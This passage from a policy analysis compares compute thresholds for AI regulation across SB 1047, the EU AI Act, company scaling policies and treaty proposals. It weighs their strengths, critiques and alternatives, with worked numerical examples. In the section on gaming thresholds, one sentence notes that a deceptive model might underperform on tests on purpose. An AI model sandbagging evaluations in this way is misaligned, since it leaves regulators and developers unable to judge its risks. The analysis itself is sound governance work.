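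SB 1047 would have required more than the Code does before training and before internal use. On a plain reading, a developer would have needed a full assessment before using a model to help build its successor, because the bill exempted only training and evaluating the model itself. Under the Code, companies are not to proceed with development or use if the risks are unacceptable, but the full assessment is required only before release, and a company could rely on the lighter tests until then.

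The Code is more demanding close to release. It normally requires independent outside evaluators, and suggests that testing teams need at least 20 business days for most risks. The hypothetical developer should therefore schedule about four weeks between finishing the model and releasing it.

### Company policies have moved away from compute

Anthropic's fourfold trigger used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. The company measured it by performance. If a new model did as well on relevant tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, its effective compute had increased fourfold, even if its training used less than four times as many operations.

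Suppose the invented developer used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for its last fully tested model and has since found methods that cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 1.6. The new model's pre-training uses 2.6 times as many operations, so its effective compute is 4.1 times as high. It reaches the fourfold mark on day 59. The developer can plan for that date but can confirm it only by taking measurements during the run.

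Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a stricter rule for pre-training. If an existing model needed ASL-3 security and the company hadn't yet put it in place, it would pause training on any new model that became equally capable. In the invented example, training would pause on day 15.

The fourfold trigger dates from the first version of the policy, in September 2023. The policy also had a time-based trigger, because Anthropic had no good way to express later fine-tuning and better prompting as effective compute. The interval was originally three months. Anthropic extended it to six in October 2024, after finding that frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

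Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, no longer has a fourfold trigger. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Effective compute appears in the policy only in an example of how to measure the pace of AI progress.

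The February 2026 rewrite also weakened the link between safeguards and further training. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic now argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development. It recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry once models can automate AI research or replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, but it doesn't commit to reaching that level unilaterally.

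OpenAI and Google DeepMind once used similar triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version ties safeguards to two capability levels, High and Critical, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute. Its 2025 versions also tie precautions to capability and recommend security levels based on RAND's scale.

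These policies are a better guide to the precautions a model needs once someone can test it. They help less with deciding how much security to build months before a training run, when the developer can only forecast the model's capability.

### Proposals for graded regimes

Belfield describes how national rules tied to training compute could develop. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and later submit a risk assessment before each run. Eventually they might need approval, as for some high-risk biological experiments. Security rules would change in a similar way, from disclosure to fixed standards. Companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach security levels SL4 or SL5. A government could enforce these rules by denying large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refuse to take part.

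Belfield's threshold was 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and would rise over time so that the rules would cover only a few developers. The precautions would get stricter as AI in general became more capable, but a run of 10^27 FLOP wouldn't automatically face stricter rules than one of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Several proposals for international treaties set stricter rules for larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four specified compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes only a ban on runs above one threshold. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* each add a lower threshold at which monitoring or licensing begins.

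| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | Ban above | Ban on clusters faster than | Invented run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None given | Banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | Needs a licence and a slower cluster |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Needs a licence |

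The caps differ by a factor of 1,000. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit anyone from repeating the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can already download. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would still allow the largest known training run, Grok 4's. Scher and colleagues also propose a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, so that developers can't keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. The reinforcement learning in the invented project would use 135 times that amount.

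Limits on computing speed give regulators time to react. The invented run averages 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s of useful work, so Miotti and colleagues' proposal would rule out its cluster even though the run's total compute is far below their cap. On a cluster with a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, pre-training would take about 260 days instead of 60.

### The case for a cap, and the objections

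Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for a cap on training compute because tests for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that someone has thought to look for. A cap also limits unknown dangers, and it takes effect before the model exists. They want to build the limit into chips and supply chains, so that breaking it would be difficult as well as illegal.

Bad forecasts also cause fewer problems under a cap than under SB 1047's approach. A developer approaching a cap can stop training, whereas one that unexpectedly crosses a threshold can't prepare for training it has already done. With a 30% margin of error, a developer would have to plan to use no more than 77% of the cap to be confident of finishing. If it misjudged and had to stop early, its model would be somewhat worse because it would miss the final phase of small updates.

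The main technical objection to a fixed compute cap is that it gets weaker as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and suggest that an expert panel lower the cap regularly. The panel could track scores on broad tests and lower the cap when a model matched the previous best performance with less compute, leaving a wide margin for errors in the tests. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP within two years.

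Lowering the cap makes it harder to enforce. Breaking a cap of 10^25 FLOP within a month takes about 10,000 H100s, which need conspicuous cooling equipment. Breaking a cap of 10^24 takes about 1,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site of this size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel. At 10^23, the roughly 100 chips needed would fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out that a determined government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

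A cap could also give companies a stronger incentive to look for better algorithms, since they couldn't use more compute, and the cap would then have to fall faster. Koopmanschap and Barten mention bans on some kinds of research as a possible response, but leave open how much these would help.

The value of a cap also depends on who else accepts it. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone applies to any company or country that limits its own runs while its competitors continue. Anthropic does promise to delay a model capable of automating AI research until it can make a strong case for safety, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay such a model if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. In both cases, Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met, and it acknowledges that it will often lack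 the information to tell.

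## Whether planned compute is a good trigger for precautions

Every rule that depends on planned compute assumes that a large run calls for more caution than a small one. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend that assumption in a paper that shares its main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, with the later study by Erben and colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, make much the same case for a legal audience. Their argument has five steps:

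1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
2. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts.
3. Compute is a single number that developers can calculate cheaply and outsiders can check without seeing the model's design or data.
4. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker and less dangerous model.
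5. Compute is therefore a good first filter. It picks out the models that need a closer look, and later tests decide what their developers have to do.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Other fields use similar thresholds to decide what needs closer review. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full risk assessment of a contaminant only if it exceeds a set concentration.

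Both papers make modest claims for the filter. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but all imperfectly. If each correlation were 0.9 and their errors were independent, compute's correlation with risk would be only about 0.73. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes, which lowers some risks, and Heim and Koessler know of no data showing whether this effect is larger than the increase in risk from greater capability.

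Heim and Koessler conclude that compute, as a crude measure, should trigger only cheap or reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator or running tests. They make an exception for security, because a developer can't wait for test results before protecting a model from theft. They accept security measures based on compute alone, provided the developer can relax them if the model turns out to be harmless.

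### How closely capability follows compute

Epoch AI's method of estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores gives a rough test of how closely the two are linked. Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models, estimated it from their scores, and compared the estimates with the known values. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. DeepSeek-V2, for example, used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24.

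That is a fairly close relationship, given that the models in Epoch AI's database span many orders of magnitude. But Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because better algorithms shift the relationship over time. It didn't use the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use when answering.

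The compute needed to reach a given ability falls as methods improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress equivalent to a doubling of compute every nine months, which cuts the compute needed by about 60% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At that rate of progress, training an equally good model in December 2026 would take about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifteenth of the EU's threshold.

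The research behind the nine-month figure predates reasoning models, and progress may have been faster since then. Magic spent $4 million on its 2026 model, which buys 2–4 × 10^24 FLOP at the rental prices used earlier for a large run. Other recipes would have needed $100 million, which buys 5–10 × 10^25 FLOP. One company's better recipe would thus have moved the model from well above the EU's threshold to well below it. However, Magic's comparison covers only how well the model predicts text, not what it could do after post-training.

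The most familiar counterexample is GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 even though Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5's final training run used less compute. Ranking models by compute can therefore put them in the wrong order, but a filter doesn't need to rank them. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and both models were probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the EU's rule would have covered both.

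Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude releases used less than 10^26 FLOP. This is a bigger problem for thresholds set at that level, because Anthropic was among the leading developers throughout the year. Most of its releases that year fell outside California's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another company in the same position might not.

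Extra compute still helps. When a developer keeps its recipe fixed, more compute lowers the loss predictably, as Marin's forecast for its Delphi models showed. Compute is a much less reliable basis for comparing models from different companies or different years, and a legal threshold requires both comparisons.

### Hooker's critique and what a filter can tolerate

In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what developers do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They argue that a threshold is a filter that only selects which models to examine, so it doesn't have to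 measure risk accurately.

That reply works for large, harmless models, because the developer can drop the extra precautions after some unnecessary tests. But a small, dangerous model that falls below the threshold never gets the tests that would correct the mistake. The case for a filter therefore depends on how often dangerous models fall below the threshold, and evidence such as Magic's result and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this is becoming more likely.

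*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 Transformer article, offers a better defence, based on abilities that no model has yet, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If these abilities appear first in the most advanced models, and those models use the most compute, testing the largest training runs should reveal the danger early. Testing every new model would take thousands of evaluations, mostly of models that could not plausibly be dangerous, and would be hardest on start-ups.

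This defence needs only a link between new abilities and new scale. Pistillo and colleagues give GPT-3 as an early example. Its smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but that is the scoring that matters for many dangerous tasks. The defence's weak point in 2026 is that new abilities can also come from better reinforcement learning on a model of ordinary size.

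### Narrow models

Compute thresholds work worst for specialised models. Heim and Koessler distinguish biological tools, which do one task such as predicting a protein's structure, from language models trained on a lot of biological data. The biological tools typically use about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

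The revoked US executive order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By mid-2024, only one model's estimated compute exceeded it. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. Researchers haven't established scaling laws for these models, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover many academic groups. A rule based on the type of training data would be easier to justify, because developers know before training whether their data consists of virus genomes, for example.

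Compute thresholds also do little about sexual images made without consent, or about risks that come from how people use a model, such as discrimination in hiring. Heim and Koessler want most AI rules to apply regardless of training compute.

### Compute spent at the time of use

A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers, either to write a longer chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and keep the best one. In an illustration by Ansari, a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 FLOP of training to gain an ability, while one that makes repeated attempts needs only 10^24. Neither the EU's threshold nor the old American one counts the compute used in answering.

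How good a substitute it is depends on how many questions the model has to answer. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model of about 910 billion parameters, and one of 10^24 produces a model of 91 billion. Suppose the small model needs 100 attempts to match one attempt by the large model, with 1,000 tokens per attempt:

| | Large model | Small model |
| --- | --- | --- |
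| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Operations per token when answering | 1.8 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per question | 1.8 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^16 |

The small model uses ten times as much compute per question, which cancels out the compute saved in training after about 6 billion questions. A popular chatbot could reach that number within weeks, so a company serving the public has a good reason to train the larger model. But someone with 10,000 hard questions would need only about 1.6 × 10^20 extra operations, which would take a single H100 about five days at 40% utilisation. A small group trying to cause harm, or a laboratory using its own model for research, is in this position.

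Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognise the right answer. They therefore help more with finding a flaw in a program, where a test confirms success, than with designing a pathogen, where checking would take laboratory work.

Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used to run a model, but nobody knows before training how much compute its future users will use. Ansari therefore leaves this compute to separate rules for the companies that run models, and still considers training thresholds useful for an early screen.

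### Cutting compute without losing ability

Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, compute is hard to game because a developer that uses less of it gets a worse model. A developer that finds a better algorithm can get an equally good model with less compute, which they describe as natural progress rather than evasion. Whether the developer meant to avoid the threshold makes little difference to a regulator deciding which models to test.

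Distillation is a clearer exception, because the new model gains ability from a stronger one whose training compute the EU doesn't count. Counting it would be hard when the stronger model belongs to another company, since the developer may not know how much compute that model took to train.

Even so, compute is harder to manipulate than test results, the obvious alternative. A company can make a model look weak by choosing the tests or by training the model to do badly on them, and Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might underperform on purpose. But a developer that wants a strong model and has no better training method still has to use the compute.

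The European think tank CERRE (2025) also objects that a threshold based on one number departs from the technologically neutral definitions the AI Act began with. Heim and Koessler share part of this concern, and advise the EU to count "operations" instead of "floating point operations" so that the rule still works if training moves to whole-number arithmetic. California's definition already covers both kinds of operation. However it is worded, though, the threshold would still treat a method that needs many operations differently from one that needs few.

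### What planned compute leaves open before training

Developers can usually forecast pre-training compute well, but post-training compute is harder to predict and has grown. Heim and Koessler avoided this problem in 2024 by recommending that rules count only pre-training compute. At the time, fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They also thought measuring compute again for every modified version of a model would be a heavy burden.

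Reinforcement learning has since made that advice look outdated, because the compute it uses adds directly to a model's abilities. Counting that compute makes the total a better guide to capability but harder to forecast, since the developer may not have planned the reinforcement learning stage when pre-training starts. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a second estimate when reinforcement learning begins, but that would still be too late for a precaution that had to be in place throughout pre-training.

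Post-training can also improve a model more than its compute would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, so a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind. They doubt that post-training would let a model catch up with others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training. GPT-5 isn't a counterexample, since the known gap in pre-training compute between it and GPT-4.5 is smaller than that.

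Outside checks on a developer's forecast are weak because cloud records and chip inventories are of limited use. Transformer argues that large-scale cheating is unlikely anyway, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is plausible for a training run at ten times the threshold, but less so for one at 1.1 times, where a developer could bring its estimate under the threshold by choosing favourable assumptions, without lying outright.

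### Two opposite pulls on a fixed threshold

Better algorithms make small runs more capable, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. But typical runs are also getting larger, so a threshold may need to rise to avoid catching more and more ordinary models. The table shows one threshold for each approach, both starting at 10^25 FLOP. The first halves every nine months, to match the falling compute needed for a fixed level of ability. The second grows about fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the largest runs have grown.

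| Years after the start | Threshold for a fixed ability | Threshold that keeps up with the largest runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^27 |

After four years, the thresholds differ by a factor of 25,000. Which is better depends on what the rule is for. A regulator looking for dangers that no model has shown before should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Transformer proposes doing this in steps, by setting the threshold just above the current generation of models, testing the next generation, and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up. A regulator trying to contain an ability already known to be dangerous would have to lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to produce.

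Lowering the threshold soon becomes impractical because it would cover too many developers and models. At the rental prices used earlier, 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $260,000–520,000, which many universities and start-ups can afford. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) already counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold needn't fall as fast as algorithms improve, because regulators may learn that models of a certain ability are fairly harmless, and society may get better at defending itself. Few people would now want strict controls on a model as good as the first GPT-4. Cheaper chips let more companies cross a threshold, but they don't make a model trained with a given amount of compute any more dangerous. Raising the threshold because chips are cheaper saves regulators and small companies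 work, but it means accepting more risk.

A threshold that follows the largest runs gives society only limited warning. Pistillo and colleagues hope that careful work at the frontier will leave time to build defences before the same abilities spread. For hacking, that time is short. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with public parameters could hack as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

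### How many models the thresholds catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% ranges that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26, with a median of 81. When they wrote, in April 2025, public estimates put about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of it would go to training released models. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when the models in each tenfold size band together received about ten times as much compute as those in the band below. Each model also took about ten times as much compute as one in the band below, so every band contained a similar number of models.

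This explains why a threshold defined relative to the largest run covers a nearly constant number of new models each year. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run through 2028. A fixed threshold covers more new models each year because the largest runs exceed it by a growing margin. If those runs grow four- or fivefold a year, the gap widens by 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude annually, and the threshold covers roughly ten more new models each year than the year before.

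Epoch AI's forecast from May 2025 is higher, at about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario had about 10 and 61 models on those dates, and its aggressive scenario had about 80 and 528. Developers publish too few figures to say with confidence which scenario came closest, but Anthropic's disclosure points towards the lower end.

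Epoch AI also produced the latest itemised count, around mid-2025. It lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Epoch AI rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 and gave no figure for eight. Twelve developers made the models, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responsible for 19 of them.

The cost of regulation probably depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models, because a company can use the same security and safety framework for all its models. Kumar and Manning also warn that their counts aren't the number of models the EU will regulate. Some models will never reach the European market, and some came out before the rules applied. Companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

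### Whether the EU will raise its threshold

*Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the law gives it. Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari's earlier paper on hardware. Their work came from an expert panel that the Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated for the Commission from September 2024 to June 2025.

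France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a revision too. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

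Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but the summary of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no change to the threshold, which was still 10^25 in December.

The argument for a threshold of 10^26 was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, and the estimate for Opus 4 was speculative. The higher threshold would have let regulators concentrate on the largest runs. In 2026, it would also have excluded most of Anthropic's new models. The Commission could still have classified those individually, but without the automatic notice that the threshold provides, it would have had to find out about each model and make a case for classifying it.

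Keeping the 10^25 threshold has drawbacks too, especially for developers of ordinary models that happen to cross it. The Act already lets them argue that their model isn't among the most advanced. Speeding up that procedure would address much of the French and German complaint while keeping leading models covered by the threshold.

### Other triggers, and what is known before training

Most alternatives to compute measure something closer to danger. Fewer of them give a regulator anything to work with before the run begins.

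| Trigger | What can be known before training starts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned training compute | A fairly good estimate, weaker for post-training | Ignores better methods |
| Developer's spending on AI | Past spending, from its accounts | Doesn't identify the risky run; can miss new companies |
| Tested capability of the new model | Only a forecast | Forecasts of particular abilities are often poor |
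| Effective compute | Partly, from small experiments | No agreed way to measure it |
| Number of users | Almost nothing for a new model | Misses internal use |
| Compute relative to the largest run | The developer's own estimate, but often not the largest run's | A competitor's run can change the threshold |

Critics of compute tend to overlook that a developer's total spending includes the experiments that lead to better methods, which the compute count for a final run leaves out. For GPT-5, OpenAI's research budget grew even though the final run shrank. A spending trigger like the one in the FRONTIER Act would cover Anthropic even if none of its models passed 10^26. But Transformer argues that money spent on a model correlates less closely with performance than training compute does. A regulator also wouldn't learn from a spending trigger when a risky run was about to start.

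Tested capability is the better basis for rules on finished models, though tests can miss some of a model's abilities. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, but the result depends on which measure of performance the developer chooses. Heim and Koessler recommended effective compute for company policies but advised regulators not to use it yet.

The number of users helps indicate how much damage a model could do if it failed. The Act lets the Commission consider it, and presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists a model's reach among the topics the Joint Research Centre's experts examined. But a stolen model, or one that a company uses only internally, can be dangerous with very few users.

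A relative threshold would solve the problem of growing numbers of covered models. Epoch AI already defines frontier models this way in its database, as those in the top ten by training compute at release. As a legal trigger, though, a relative threshold could stop covering a run whose risks hadn't changed. With Grok 4 as the largest run, a threshold of one tenth of the largest run's compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a competitor then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a run of 10^26 would no longer be covered. A regulator that received confidential estimates from every large developer could publish a new threshold once a year, so that companies at least knew which one applied when they planned a run.

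Regulators can also combine planned compute with the test results for the developer's previous model, which are available before training starts. The developer of the invented 600-billion-parameter model plans to use about three times as much compute as it used for its last model. If that earlier model came close to a danger threshold, stronger security would be justified from the first day, whether or not the new run crossed 10^26. Anthropic's former fourfold trigger worked on a similar principle. Regulators would still need a fixed compute threshold for companies training their first large model, because those companies have no earlier results.
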